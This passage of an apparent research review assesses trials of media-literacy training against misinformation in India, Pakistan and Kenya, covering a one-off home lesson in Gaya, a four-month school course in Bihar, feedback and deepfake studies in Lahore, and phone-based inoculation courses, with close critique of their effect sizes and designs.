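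The 17.5% improvement among the online Indians was small in absolute terms. Untrained participants rated mainstream headlines only about 0.36 points above false ones, and the tips widened that gap by 0.06 points. The tips also reduced trust in real news somewhat. Acceptance of false headlines fell from 49% to 44%, and acceptance of mainstream ones from 63% to 60%. If those rates applied to 100 messages of which 90 were true, people would reject an average of 0.5 more false messages and 2.7 more true ones.

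The balance depends on what people read. Guess and colleagues used Americans' browsing records to estimate that the tips would raise the share of stories judged correctly from 62.9% to 64.6%. Americans got most of their news from well-known outlets, and the tips seemed if anything to increase trust in those outlets, but forwarded WhatsApp messages rarely carry a well-known outlet's name. The subject may matter too, since *A Health Media Literacy Intervention Increases Skepticism of Both Inaccurate and Accurate Cancer News* found that tips made Americans more doubtful of both false and true reports.

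### Why the lessons did so little

The Gaya experiment had about an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of 0.15 SD. It could well have missed an effect of 0.11 SD, which is what the written tips had on online Indians' ratings of false headlines, although the two scales are not strictly comparable. A small benefit is therefore still possible, but a large one is unlikely, and a small one would hardly justify sending an interviewer to every home. Chance could have affected the party results far more because they rest on much smaller groups.

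Inexperience with the internet may explain why the tips didn't help participants in rural Uttar Pradesh, where most people had never used WhatsApp and had little reason to think about online headlines. Poor understanding of the tips can't fully explain it, because only 28% of the online Indians, who did improve, answered every question about the tips correctly, compared with 24% of the rural participants. The tips had similar effects among WhatsApp users in both surveys, but the rural survey included only about 400 of them, too few for a firm estimate. The rural survey is therefore weak evidence about voters who receive political messages on their phones.

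Every participant in Gaya used WhatsApp, most of them often. Those who said they understood the app well were worse at judging the stories and gained no more from the lesson than others. But people can know how to use WhatsApp without knowing how to check a photograph, and the study did not record whether anyone tried a reverse image search after the interviewer left.

Partisan resistance could explain the average effect of zero in Gaya if BJP supporters really did get worse, since their losses would cancel out the other camp's gains. The two studies' findings do not necessarily conflict. Facebook's tips mentioned no party, whereas Badrinathan's interviewers spent part of the visit debunking stories about the BJP at the height of a bitter campaign. A trainer could avoid partisan resistance by using nonpolitical examples, but then people would not practice on the kind of message that matters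 in an election.

The short training time probably matters most, although the evidence is indirect. Gains in the online Indian sample were no longer detectable after about 19 days, when only 42% of participants returned for the second survey, and Badrinathan waited two weeks before testing anyone on the full set of stories. Participants in Gaya may have forgotten what they learned, or never learned it. Party workers and election officials were also visiting them several times a day, so one more visitor may have made little impression. Forgetting and partisanship may also work together. In *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted*, an experiment with 415 people, warnings about false headlines helped briefly before political bias returned. The obvious remedy is more teaching, repeated over a longer period, and *Countering Misinformation* reports a trial of this with more than 13,500 teenagers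 in Bihar.

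## Four months of classes for teenagers in Bihar

Badrinathan found that the hour-long lesson in Gaya had no average benefit two weeks later. In *Countering Misinformation Early*, Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues (2025) tested a longer course in the same state, the Bihar Information and Media Literacy Initiative (BIMLI), which had four 90-minute classes over 14 weeks. Schools in Finland, New Jersey and elsewhere already teach media literacy as a series of lessons with a teacher. Yet Amar and colleagues knew of no rigorous trial of such a course, apart from a small six-week study in Nigeria whose methods they considered weak.

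### How the trial worked

Jeevika, a Bihar state agency best known for lending and farming programmes, provided 100 community libraries in 32 districts. The researchers chose 583 villages, about six within three kilometres of each library. Jeevika's staff then visited homes with children in grades 8 to 12 and offered a free government certificate course, without revealing the subject. About 23 pupils per village signed up.

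The researchers then randomly assigned 294 villages to media literacy and 289 to conversational English, so a prior interest in misinformation cannot explain a difference between the groups. The English classes also gave the comparison group a similar amount of group work and contact with a teacher.

The 13,592 pupils were 13 to 18 years old, with an average age of just under 15. They had to pass a short Hindi reading test and confirm that they could attend, so the intent-to-treat results apply to willing pupils who could read. Villages near the libraries were also somewhat more developed than those further away. For both reasons, a programme for all of Bihar's teenagers might achieve less.

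Jeevika's local workers reminded families about each class, and pupils received notebooks, snacks and the promise of a certificate. Just over half attended all four sessions. Average attendance was about three sessions, or roughly four and a half hours of teaching.

### What the sessions taught

In the first session, teachers defined misinformation and explained the harm it can do. They used Indian examples, such as doctored images in WhatsApp groups, rumours that put people off vaccines, and lynchings that followed viral messages.

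In the second session, pupils learned why people believe false claims. Posters used fables to illustrate confirmation bias, the tendency to accept whatever fits one's existing beliefs. The class also discussed how news outlets slant stories, for instance by scapegoating minorities.

The third session, the most practical, covered how to judge a source, check a claim and decide whether to pass it on. Teachers explained reverse image search, WhatsApp's "forwarded many times" mark and Indian fact-checking sites, using printed material because the classes ran offline. They did not recommend particular news outlets, since so much information in rural Bihar comes from friends and relatives. They taught pupils to notice emotional language, to avoid trusting a message just because it came from their own community, and to find the right authority for the subject, such as the local government health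 worker for a medical claim.

The fourth session dealt with vaccines and with relatives who spread false stories. In one exercise, one pupil played a parent repeating a false claim at dinner and another played the child responding. Pupils also took home summary sheets and assignments, some of which involved discussing the lessons with their families.

The examples were mainly about health. Amar and colleagues were working with a government agency, so they told teachers to avoid politics. The published outline mentions doctored images but nothing made with AI.

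### Results soon after the course

Interviewers reached 12,008 pupils at home one to five weeks after the last class, with similar losses in both groups. Each pupil rated the accuracy of four true and four false health claims on a four-point scale. Teachers had discussed only two of the eight in class. The table shows the main results, along with those from a telephone survey about four months after the course.

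| Outcome | Soon after the course | About four months later |
|---|---|---|
| Discernment, health claims | +0.32 SD | +0.26 SD |
| Rejecting false health claims | +0.50 SD | +0.33 SD |
| Accepting true health claims | −0.08 SD | −0.06 SD, within the margin of error |
| Discernment, political stories | not tested | +0.31 SD |
| Discernment in what to share | +0.21 SD | not reported |
| Judging the credibility of sources | +0.21 SD | +0.10 SD |
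| Health preferences | +0.21 SD | not reported |
| Willingness to act against misinformation | no detectable effect | not reported |
| Parents' discernment, health claims | not tested | +0.27 SD |

The intent-to-treat gain of 0.32 SD moved the median pupil from the 50th to the 61st percentile of the comparison group, and is well above the 0.11 SD that Amar and colleagues cite for written tips in India. Pupils' memory of the two claims that teachers had discussed explains only a little of the gain, since the December 2024 draft of *Countering Misinformation Early* reports an effect of 0.27 SD without those claims. Dropout is also unlikely to explain the gain, because the missing trained pupils would have had to score 1.43 SD worse than expected to make the result statistically insignificant.

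Trained pupils became more doubtful about all four false claims. The change was largest for the claim that cow urine cures COVID-19 (0.44) and smallest for the claim that phone towers cause cancer (0.18). The article gives these figures in standard deviations, but they are probably points on the four-point scale, because the same table in the draft has standard errors as low as 0.007. In a sample of 12,000, a standard error in SD units could hardly be below 0.017. If the figures are scale points, the cow urine result is equivalent to 44 in every 100 pupils moving one step down the scale, for example from "somewhat accurate" to "not very accurate".

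Ratings of the true claims fell by no more than 0.04 on the same scale. This is only weak evidence that the classes did not make pupils more sceptical in general, because the claims concerned seat belts, handwashing, smoking and the COVID-19 vaccine, and nearly everyone already accepted them. A pupil who had become suspicious of most messages might still believe that smoking causes lung cancer. Amar and colleagues also argue that a little extra doubt is reasonable in India, where prominent news channels presented video-game footage as real combat during the 2025 conflict with Pakistan.

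Pupils became better at judging sources mainly because they trusted poor ones less. When interviewers asked which sources they would rely on in a family medical emergency, trained pupils put less trust in WhatsApp forwards and traditional remedies, but also very slightly less in government leaflets and hospital doctors. Their health preferences shifted mostly away from home remedies and traditional healers, with a smaller rise in confidence in vaccines.

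The course had no overall effect on willingness to act against misinformation. To measure this, the researchers asked pupils to do more than state an opinion. Pupils entered a lottery and chose either a newspaper subscription or an entertainment magazine as their prize. They could also volunteer as "truth ambassadors", who would help local government counter rumours in a crisis. The share choosing the newspaper rose by about one percentage point, which is within the margin of error. Most pupils in both groups gave the answers the researchers hoped for, so there was little room for improvement.

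Amar and colleagues report that the course did make boys more willing to act, and suggest that social norms held girls back. The evidence for this difference is weak. If the course affected boys and girls equally, chance would still produce a gap this large about 15% of the time. The gap is clearer for attitudes, such as whether pupils said they would refuse to pass on a friend's false story.

The theory lessons seem to have had little effect. Trained pupils were no better at recognising confirmation bias, and according to the draft they scored 0.14 SD lower on questions about how news can be slanted. The definitions taught in the second session were probably not what helped them judge claims.

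### Four months later, and on politics

The telephone survey took place after India's 2024 general election. Interviewers tried to contact 4,933 randomly chosen households and reached 2,059 pupils. These pupils closely resembled those the interviewers could not reach, including in their earlier discernment scores.

About 80% of the original gain in discernment remained. The 95% confidence interval for the later effect runs from 0.17 to 0.35 SD, so anywhere from about half to all of the gain may have lasted. For false claims alone, roughly two thirds of the effect remained. Amar and colleagues say that the extra doubt about true claims was no longer detectable, but the estimate had changed only from −0.08 to −0.06 SD, and the telephone sample was too small to distinguish an effect of that size from zero.

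The survey also included political stories that had gone viral during the election. Trained pupils were 0.31 SD better at telling the true stories from the false, even though their teachers had avoided politics. They rejected more of the false stories and accepted the true ones as often as before, so general scepticism does not explain the gain. Memory does not explain it either, because neither the classes nor the first survey had included these stories. This is strong evidence that a habit of checking can carry over from one subject to another, at least among teenagers answering a survey.

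The study is much weaker evidence about synthetic media. The health items were plain statements. The article does not describe any of the political stories as AI-generated, and it reports no separate result for synthetic media. The survey was conducted by telephone, so interviewers presumably read the stories aloud. Even if a story had begun as a deepfake, pupils would have judged a description of it without seeing the picture or video.

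Interviewers also asked pupils what they would mainly do if someone they knew told them something false. The draft reports these answers as proportions, which are easier to picture than standard deviations.

| Main reaction | English classes | Media literacy classes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stress that it is false | 35% | 17% | −18 points |
| Show the person how to check it | 22% | 30% | +8 points |
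| Tell the person off for spreading it | 13% | 13% | 0 |
| Urge the person not to share it | 30% | 40% | +10 points |

The share of pupils who said they would simply insist the claim was false fell by half. More chose responses that might work better in a family group, where flatly contradicting an older relative is awkward. But these are only intentions, and in the first survey trained pupils were no more likely than others to say they would correct a friend.

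### From children to parents

Interviewers also questioned a parent or guardian of each pupil in the telephone survey. Parents of trained pupils were 0.27 SD better at judging health claims than parents in the comparison group, although nobody had taught them directly. Like their children, they rejected more false claims and were no more doubtful about true ones.

Parents who received the lessons second-hand gained as much as the children who attended. This may be the trial's most useful result for elections, because parents can vote and are more likely to control the household phone. Pupils had summary sheets their parents could have seen and homework to discuss with them, so the lessons could plausibly have spread, but it is surprising that parents gained as much as their children. Some parents may have overheard their child's interview or asked for help with an answer, which would make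 the effect look larger than it was.

The parents' gains may also have been limited to health. Amar and colleagues found no robust effect on any other outcome measured among parents, so the trial provides no firm evidence that parents became better at judging political stories.

### Was the problem delivery or resistance?

Amar and colleagues argue that earlier lessons in poorer countries may have failed because they were poorly delivered and did not suit local conditions, not only because people resisted correction. Those lessons were given only once, and many interventions were just tips or reminders that assumed people already knew how to judge a claim. If Amar and colleagues are right, political loyalty is a smaller obstacle than the Gaya results suggested, and governments could overcome much of the problem by teaching better and for longer.

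The cow urine result supports the view that identity doesn't make people unteachable. Politicians from the Hindu nationalist BJP have promoted such remedies, and 91% of the pupils were Hindu, so this should have been one of the hardest beliefs to change if identity prevented learning. It changed the most, though memory may have helped if it was one of the two claims that teachers had discussed. The researchers also found no sign that the course worked less well for pupils from homes that supported the BJP.

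That comparison is not conclusive. Jeevika's involvement prevented the researchers from asking families about their politics, so they asked 1,664 local leaders how each caste community in their village usually voted and assigned households a party on that basis. This method is reasonable but misclassifies some families, which tends to hide real differences. The draft's comparison includes about 6,900 pupils and could have missed a gap of around 0.1 SD. It also covers only the first survey, which was about health. In Gaya, BJP supporters seemed to resist the training when false stories favoured their party, and Amar and colleagues do not report whether pupils from BJP homes improved on such stories.

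The evidence on how the amount of teaching affects results is weaker still. Pupils who attended one session showed no detectable gain. Discernment improved among those who attended two, while health preferences changed only among those who attended three or more. This pattern may not mean that pupils need a minimum number of sessions, because they chose how many to attend. Girls, younger pupils and those who knew more science attended more often, and the keenest may have learned more from each class. Amar and colleagues acknowledge this bias, but they could not afford to randomly assign different numbers of sessions, which would have been the proper test.

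The course also differed from the Gaya visit in several ways that have nothing to do with its length:

- **Age.** Participants in Gaya were 27 on average. In their draft, Amar and colleagues explain that they chose teenagers partly because adults with settled loyalties often resist correction, which is close to the explanation that the published article plays down.
- **Subject.** Health claims usually have an answer that a teacher can state without taking sides. The interviewers in Gaya were debunking stories about the ruling party during an election campaign.
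- **Setting.** Pupils learned with classmates in a library, over several months. In Gaya a stranger gave one lesson in the participant's home.
- **Authority.** The course came with a government certificate, the backing of an agency that many families trusted, and 50 teachers chosen from 400 applicants.

The tests also differed. People in Gaya already rejected most of the false stories before any training, whereas 55% of the untrained pupils in the later trial believed that exorcism could cure a snake bite, so a decent lesson had more room to help the pupils.

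Some of these explanations are less convincing than others, because the parents' results suggest that adults can learn and the pupils' results on political stories suggest that the benefits are not confined to health. But neither result shows that adults can improve at judging political stories, the skill that matters most in an election. The Gaya experiment tested this and found no average gain. A longer course might succeed where that visit failed, but nobody in Bihar has tried one on adults.

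Good teaching probably explains part of the success. A different recruiter found the English teachers, mainly in local schools, so the results reflect the teachers as well as the syllabus. In the draft, discernment gains were 0.17 SD larger where the teacher was a woman, although the researchers did not assign teachers at random. If skilled teachers were essential, adding hours with ordinary teachers might achieve little, though Amar and colleagues would still be right that delivery matters. They warn against assuming that the course would work as well in ordinary public schools without the same support. Stanford Social Innovation Review reports that a follow-up in Brazilian public schools will compare two ways of teaching media literacy.

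### How far the results apply to voters

Most of the pupils were too young to vote in 2024. Nearly all will be old enough by India's next general election, due in 2029, but that is five years after the course ended, and the researchers have measured its effects only up to about four months afterward. Schools could repeat the lessons closer to voting age, but they could not easily reach the adults who make up most of the electorate. The Stanford Social Innovation Review article raises this concern and also warns that politicians who benefit from false stories may not want schools to teach the course.

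Only 11.5% of pupils owned a phone and 19% used the internet, so most had little chance to try a reverse image search or look for WhatsApp's "Forwarded" label after class. Pupils with more access to phones and media gained about as much as the others, so the lessons may well suit people who use messaging apps. However, researchers did not observe anyone using these apps. Pupils said they had checked facts more often in the previous two months, but researchers had no record of what they checked or forwarded.

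In the surveys, an interviewer presented each claim and asked whether it was accurate, but people reading a family chat get no such prompt. Someone who knows a little about medicine could also doubt the false health claims, such as that cow urine cures COVID-19, without checking where they came from. A cloned voice announcing that a polling station has moved could sound entirely reasonable, so the most relevant habit from the course would be finding the right authority to check with, in this case election officials. Teachers practised that habit with pupils only for health, and neither survey tested it on a recording.

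## Videos, personal feedback and audio deepfakes in Pakistan

Most adults will never attend a four-month course, so a programme for voters needs to be much shorter. In 2019 two researchers at Lahore University of Management Sciences (LUMS), the economist Ayesha Ali and the computer scientist Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, tested a three-minute video, both on its own and followed by feedback on each viewer's mistakes. They have since studied deepfakes.

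### The 2019 experiment in Lahore

Ali and Qazi (2021) recruited 750 people from low- and middle-income parts of the city for *Countering Misinformation on Social Media Through Educational Interventions*. Half were women, the average age was 29, and 96% had WhatsApp. Their digital literacy was low by the standards of most online surveys, but 85% said they could use social media without help and 78% said they could search on Google.

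A male and a female interviewer visited each home together. They showed the participant printed screenshots of three true and three false stories from social media, played an Urdu recording of each, and asked whether each story was true. The next step depended on the participant's neighbourhood, because the researchers had randomly assigned 150 small areas, with five participants in each, to three equal groups. They assigned whole areas so that neighbours would not pass the lesson on to the comparison group.

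- **Comparison group:** no training.
- **Video group:** a video in Urdu that explained why people make false news and gave three signs of it. These were a missing or untrustworthy source, poor quality (such as an altered image or clumsy language), and content meant to provoke strong emotions.
- **Feedback group:** the same video, after which the interviewer went back through the three false stories with printed cards. For each one, the interviewer told the participant whether they had judged it correctly and pointed out the signs that gave it away.

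Interviewers returned within nine days and again four to six weeks after that, and almost all participants stayed in the study. Across the two visits, the interviewers asked them about seventeen new stories, eleven of which were false.

### A small gain, partly from general scepticism

The video alone had no detectable effect. The feedback group identified false stories better than the comparison group by 0.14 SD. This gain showed no sign of fading, at 0.12 SD on the first return visit and 0.15 SD on the second. The final version, which Ali and Qazi published in 2023 under the same title, combines the results for true and false stories. The feedback group's share of correct answers was 3.3 percentage points higher, a 4.5% improvement, or about one extra correct answer in every 30 stories.

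The 0.14 SD gain in Lahore is not directly comparable with the 0.32 SD from the school-age course in Bihar, because Ali and Qazi divided by the standard deviation of single right-or-wrong answers, which vary more than people's scores over a whole test. The Lahore gain would look larger if it were divided by the standard deviation of whole-test scores.

Ali and Qazi separated people's general tendency to call more stories fake from any additional improvement on stories that really were false. The general tendency accounted for roughly two fifths of the gain on false stories and the additional improvement for the rest, but neither part was large enough to rule out chance. Acceptance of true stories also fell slightly, within the margin of error.

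Ali and Qazi argue that participants were not simply trying to please the interviewers. They included two invented stories that had never circulated, and the feedback group was no more likely than the comparison group to reject them. But about 90% of both groups rejected these stories, which left little room for a difference. Ali and Qazi also simulated a feedback group that called stories fake at random, and its results did not match the real ones. Random guessing is easy to rule out, though, and a more plausible explanation is that people were no better at telling true stories from false ones but needed more convincing to believe any story.

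The experiment was small for an effect of this size. When Ali and Qazi registered the trial as *Digital Literacy and the Spread of Misinformation in Pakistan* (2019), they calculated that it could reliably detect an effect of 0.30 SD, or somewhat less after adjusting for participants' earlier answers. The true effect of video and feedback on false stories could therefore be close to zero or nearly double the estimate. The experiment could also have missed a small benefit from the video alone, so it does not prove that feedback was essential.

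### Women and less experienced users

The average combines different results for men and women. In the preprint, men's gain came entirely from better discernment. Women became more likely to call both true and false stories fake, and the increase was no larger for the false ones.

Women in the sample had less experience with phones and the internet than men. For example, 75% of women could connect to WiFi or mobile data, compared with 91% of men. Inexperience may explain why women learned less about false stories, because women with higher digital literacy improved more on false stories. Inexperience does not explain their extra doubt about true stories, which was similar at all levels of digital literacy. Each group contained only about 125 women, so the finding should be tested in a larger sample before anyone designs a programme around it.

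Among men and women with high digital literacy, taken together, the lesson's effect on false stories was almost twice the average. Among those with low digital literacy, whom Ali and Qazi most wanted to help, it was 0.07 SD, within the margin of error.

It also worked less well on political stories and better on those about health, safety and food. That is discouraging for elections, although the pupils in Bihar did improve on political stories. Training helped more when a story included an image, perhaps because participants had learned to notice poor editing. But the fakes were from 2019, and current image generators leave far fewer obvious flaws.

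The feedback group was less likely, by 0.16 SD, to say they would discuss a story with friends and family, whether the story was true or false. They were no more likely to say they would search for the story online, and no less likely to say they would share it. Ali and Qazi could not check what participants actually forwarded.

Fifteen months later, interviewers phoned participants and asked about COVID-19 rumours. The groups did not differ overall, possibly because public information campaigns had already reached everyone. Among people who had not heard a particular rumour before, the feedback group judged it more accurately by 0.09 SD. Ali and Qazi interpret this as a sign of lasting benefit. However, they tested several outcomes and this one was barely statistically significant, so the result from about six weeks after the lesson is much better evidence of persistence.

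### Why feedback might work where advice does not

People can watch a video about false news and assume that it concerns somebody else. Feedback makes that harder, because an interviewer explains why a story the participant has just called true is false. Ali and Qazi cite research showing that people pay more attention to personalised information and remember more when somebody corrects their errors. In Lahore, the participants who scored worst at the start gained most from the feedback, which fits this explanation, although they also had the most room to improve.

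Another of their results counts against the idea that feedback works by reducing overconfidence. At the start, 44% of participants said they had never fallen for false news. This group gained no more from feedback than the rest, although it should have gained more if feedback helped mainly by showing people that they could be fooled.

Feedback may instead reduce the effort of checking. Ali and Qazi set out this idea in a model of someone who prefers news that fits their beliefs but also wants to know the truth. Let *d* be the distance between a false story and what the person already believes. Let δ be the benefit of judging it correctly, χ the cost of being fooled, and *E* the cost of the extra thinking needed to expose it. In a simplified form of the model, the person rejects the story when

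(δ + χ)(1 + *d*²) > *E*.

If a story matches someone's beliefs exactly, *d* is zero, and they reject it only when the stakes, δ + χ, exceed the effort *E*. Training reduces *E* by giving them simple rules, so even a committed partisan could learn to reject a false story that suits their views. A health rumour has a higher χ than most political gossip because believing it can make someone ill, which fits the larger effect on health stories.

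The evidence for this mechanism is suggestive at best. The feedback group spent about six seconds less on each story than the comparison group (the average was 94 seconds), and more often mentioned a bad source as the reason for their answer. But they were also faster when they wrongly rejected true stories, so they may have saved some of that time by dismissing stories too hastily.

The design cannot separate the effect of the personal score from the effect of the conversation around it. The feedback group had more of the interviewer's time and three worked examples that the video group did not receive. Badrinathan's interviewers in Gaya also explained real false stories face to face, with no benefit on average, which suggests that worked examples alone are not enough. People in Lahore had to commit to an answer first, but the two experiments also differed in participants, subject matter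 and political climate. A group that received the same explanations without hearing its own scores would have shown whether the scores mattered.

### Delivering feedback to millions of people

A pair of interviewers making eight home visits a day would need 125,000 working days to reach a million voters. Ali and Qazi propose using platforms instead. When fact-checkers find that a story is false, Facebook could tell the users who engaged with it, show them a short video and explain the signs they missed, using synthetic speech for those who prefer to listen.

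WhatsApp cannot give this kind of feedback in private chats because it cannot read them. A chatbot could offer a quiz with known true and false items and explain each mistake, but it would reach only people who chose to take it. Nobody in the Lahore experiment received feedback from a machine, so the results do not show whether that would work without an interviewer present.

Interviews with poorer Pakistanis suggest that help checking a message when they doubt it might suit them better than a lesson. Sohail, Hassan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Misinformation Resilience in Pakistan*, worked with 41 adults who mostly judged content by whether it looked real and turned to elders or educated relatives when unsure. One participant estimated that checking a story against established news channels took 15 to 20 minutes. Many forwarded warnings because they felt a duty to protect others. The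 participants liked the idea of a checking tool inside WhatsApp, and the researchers built a prototype app that combines quick answers with gradual teaching. Fifteen people responded well to the app in a usability test, but the researchers did not measure whether it helped them tell true content from false.

Audio is another cheap option, especially for people who read little. Ali and Qazi (2025), in *Impact of Using Generative AI based Podcasts for Countering Misinformation*, registered a trial of a ten-minute podcast made with Google's NotebookLM, which turns documents into a spoken conversation. Half of the 250 participants were to hear the podcast and half an unrelated recording, and all would then judge a set of stories. Ali and Qazi have not posted any results. With 125 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only an effect of about 0.35 SD or more, which is slightly larger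 than the effect of the four-month course in Bihar. A null result would therefore be little help in deciding whether podcasts are worth sending. The trial would also measure only what listeners could do immediately afterwards.

### Fake recordings of public figures

In Facebook's *Q&A with Ayesha Ali* (2021), Ali explained the turn towards deepfakes by saying that voice messages are popular with people who have difficulty reading. They are also hard to check. A fact-checker quoted in Mazhar's *When Reality is Manufactured* points out that an audio clip has no visual clues and that there is often no original recording to compare it with. Pakistani experts in the same article add that few AI tools can analyse Urdu and other local languages well.

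The team has now carried out its audio study, according to LUMS's *Understanding the Impact of Digital Literacy on Misinformation in Pakistan* (2026). Participants heard true and false news as audio deepfakes, and the team randomly varied the story and the public figure's voice. The team also tested a programme in which influential community members spread awareness messages, which fits Sohail and colleagues' finding that people ask trusted acquaintances for advice. LUMS gives no results for either the audio study or the programme.

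The random variation could show whether people believe a claim because it sounds plausible or because a politician they trust seems to be making it. If far more people believed a false story in one voice than in another, the voice itself would be affecting whether they believed it.

But if every recording was a deepfake, as LUMS's description implies, the study could not measure whether listeners can tell a cloned voice from a real one. A participant who heard a true story in a cloned voice and called it true would be right about the news and still mistaken about the recording. Researchers would need to include genuine speech as well, because listeners often doubt real voices. In the tests that *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026) describes, people judged genuine recordings less accurately than most kinds of fake.

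### The 2023 deepfake trial

The team's largest trial comes closest to testing whether training protects people against synthetic media. In *Countering Deepfake Misinformation Among Low Digital Literacy Populations*, Ali, Qazi and Raza (2023) planned to test four treatments. They aimed to recruit 2,800 people in Lahore between September 2023 and 1 February 2024, a week before Pakistan's general election.

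| Treatment | What participants receive | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy reminder | Advice to consider whether claims are accurate, and a warning that deepfakes exist | People with no training |
| Tips | Signs of false news, including deepfakes | People who have had only the reminder |
| Inoculation | Examples of misinformation and the tactics its makers use | People who have had only the reminder |
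| Fact-checking | Instruction in using a fact-checking service | People who have had only the reminder |

The results are not public. The registry entry, last updated in January 2024, describes the trial as under way. Dr. Ayesha Ali's LUMS profile lists a paper on a deepfake field experiment as "In Progress", and Dr. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi's LUMS profile lists no publication from the trial.

The closest thing to a finding is the abstract of a talk, Qazi's *Protecting the Vulnerable*, which describes a randomised experiment on political misinformation and deepfakes with the same four treatments. Some treatments improved people's ability to tell true from false, while others may have made them more sceptical "even towards accurate information". The abstract gives no figures and does not say which treatments had which effect, so it can't help a government choose between tips and inoculation. It does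 suggest that the scepticism Ali and Qazi saw among women in 2019 was not a one-off.

The full results, when they appear, should be fairly precise, because groups of 700 give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.15 SD in people's scores. Participants would also be judging deepfakes, which the studies of the Gaya visit and the Bihar course did not test.

The two-stage design makes the later treatments harder to interpret. Participants first judge a set of stories, and the researchers then tell them which were true, so that nobody leaves with false beliefs about politicians. Before the second stage, the comparison group also receives the accuracy reminder, which warns about deepfakes. The feedback is ethically sensible, but if it helps, as it seemed to in 2019, the comparison group has already had some effective training. The second stage would then show how much the tips, inoculation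 and fact-checking lessons each add to that training, and probably understate their benefit over no training at all.

The main outcome is the share of stories that people judge correctly. That share alone cannot show whether people have become more sceptical of all stories, so the researchers will also need to report separate results for true stories, deepfakes and other false stories. In an online experiment with 302 Pakistanis, fact-checks reduced false beliefs, most of all among the most misinformed (*How effective are fact-checks in Pakistan and who engages with them?*, 2025). But a good result for the fact-checking lesson would not show whether people use the service unprompted. The registered plan includes no later test and no record of what participants do in their own chats, so the trial cannot show whether a lesson given in September would still help a voter who receives a cloned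 voice in February.

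## Prebunking by phone in Kenya, Nigeria, India and Brazil

The Pakistani deepfake trial includes an inoculation lesson, but its results are not public. Other researchers have tested inoculation on larger groups, often through the phones on which people receive false stories. A text message costs far less than a home visit, so phone lessons could reach many more voters than the classes in Bihar did.

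### How inoculation is supposed to work

According to inoculation theory, which the psychologist William McGuire proposed in 1961, someone who has already met and rejected a weak version of an argument should find it easier to resist a strong one. The process has four steps:

1. The teacher warns people that somebody may try to mislead them. The sense of threat is meant to make them pay attention.
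2. They see a weakened example of the deception. Sander van der Linden and Jon Roozenbeek, two leading advocates of the method, write that the goal is to "raise eyebrows (antibodies) without convincing (infecting)", in a passage quoted by the Pulitzer Center.
3. The teacher refutes the example, either with facts or by explaining the trick behind it.
4. When people later meet the real thing, they remember the answer and reject it.

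Refuting a claim with facts protects people mainly against that claim, while teaching them to recognize a trick is supposed to protect them against any claim that uses it, including future ones. Bad News, a free browser game that over a million people have played, teaches six such tricks. Players pretend to spread misinformation and win followers by using techniques such as impersonating people and provoking outrage. *Re-Examining the Bad News Game*, by Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, quotes the game's designers, who hope for a "broad-spectrum vaccine against misinformation".

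That hope matters for synthetic media because trainers can't show voters deepfakes that haven't been made yet. A voter who has learned how impostors use fake accounts might also become suspicious of a cloned voice. None of the experiments below was designed to test this, so they show only whether the general method works.

Researchers also use the word "inoculation" loosely. Some lessons they call inoculation contain no weakened example, and EGAP's *Mercury Project Spotlight* uses the word for repeated fact-checks sent over WhatsApp in South Africa.

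### Five days of text messages in Kenya

Athey, Cersosimo and colleagues (2022) ran the largest trial of a phone course, reported in *Emotion- versus Reasoning-Based Drivers of Misinformation Sharing*. They wanted to know whether people share misinformation because they fail to recognise it or because they react before thinking, so they designed a course for each problem.

Kenyans who clicked on a Facebook advertisement could earn mobile airtime by taking a free course and answering surveys. After the first survey, the researchers randomly assigned them to five groups. Three groups received a course of one short message a day for five days, by WhatsApp or SMS, and had to answer some questions before they could continue. Athey (2022), in *Inoculation against misinformation*, the trial's registration, describes the planned lessons:

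- The emotions course taught people to "Stop and Think" when a post made them feel afraid, angry or superior.
- The reasoning course, which the registration calls "Tactics", covered misleading graphs, imposter websites and eyewitness footage.
- The combined course taught both in shortened form, so that it was no longer than the others.

Instead of these lessons, a fourth group received daily messages that the registration describes as reminders that misinformation is harmful. The fifth group received nothing until after the second survey.

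In each survey, participants saw six misleading posts and three true ones and said whether they would share them. The researchers had written an accurate version and three misleading versions of each of 15 facts. Participants who saw the accurate version of a fact in the first survey saw a misleading version of it in the second. The main outcome was how often participants who were willing to share the accurate version were also willing to share the misleading one.

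The three courses reduced that rate by an average of 28% relative to the group that received no course. If people without a course would share 50 out of 100 such posts, people who had taken one would share 36. About two months later, 88% of the effect remained, so the courses still reduced the rate by about 25%.

The trial's summary table also includes results for true posts. It covers every post in the second survey, including misleading posts whose accurate version a participant had not wanted to share.

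| Group | People who finished | Would share misleading posts | Would share true posts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No course | 1,628 | 54.6% | 68.0% | 13.4 points |
| Daily messages without lessons | 1,790 | 46.5% | 60.7% | 14.2 points |
| Reasoning course | 1,690 | 40.4% | 55.0% | 14.6 points |
| Combined course | 1,740 | 37.1% | 52.2% | 15.1 points |
| Emotions course | 1,836 | 35.3% | 51.9% | 16.6 points |

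Averaged over the three courses, people who took a course became less willing to share both misleading posts, by 17 percentage points, and true ones, by 15 points. The gap between the two, a measure of discernment in sharing, widened by only two points, or about 0.07 SD, compared with a gain of 0.21 SD on a similar measure after the four-month course in Bihar. The average two-point gain shrinks to about one point if each Kenyan group is compared with its own answers before the course.

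Suppose someone receives 100 messages, 90 of them true, and forwards them at the rates in the table. Without a course, they would forward about 5.5 false messages and 61 true ones. After a course, they would forward about 3.8 false messages and 48 true ones. The share of forwarded messages that are false would fall only from 8.2% to 7.3%.

Still, not forwarding a true message does much less harm than disbelieving it, and others in a family group would probably not miss most of the 13 messages. A government that wants fewer rumours might accept that people also share fewer true messages. But the reduction in sharing does not show that people became much better at recognising misinformation.

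The emotions course did best. Its advantage over the reasoning course was statistically significant on misleading posts and borderline in discernment. Athey and colleagues report that it worked best on posts that manipulated emotions and did no worse than the other courses on posts that used misleading reasoning. This could mean that pausing to think helps against many tricks, as inoculation theory predicts, or equally that the course made people reluctant to share posts of every kind. The combined course may have done no better than its parts because it had to cover twice the material in the same space.

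People who received daily messages without the lessons showed nearly half of the average fall in sharing misleading posts, so part of the effect did not come from the lessons. The messages may have worked as a reminder, or participants may have guessed from them which answer the researchers hoped for.

The results also describe only the people who stayed in the study, so the 28% figure is not an intent-to-treat effect. Of the 22,526 who completed the first survey, 8,684 completed the second, and 5,316 answered the follow-up seven to eleven weeks later. If those who dropped out learned nothing, the average effect on everyone offered a course would be less than half as large. People who finished also earned about four dollars in airtime, which election commissions are unlikely to pay each voter.

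### Reminders and labels on Messenger

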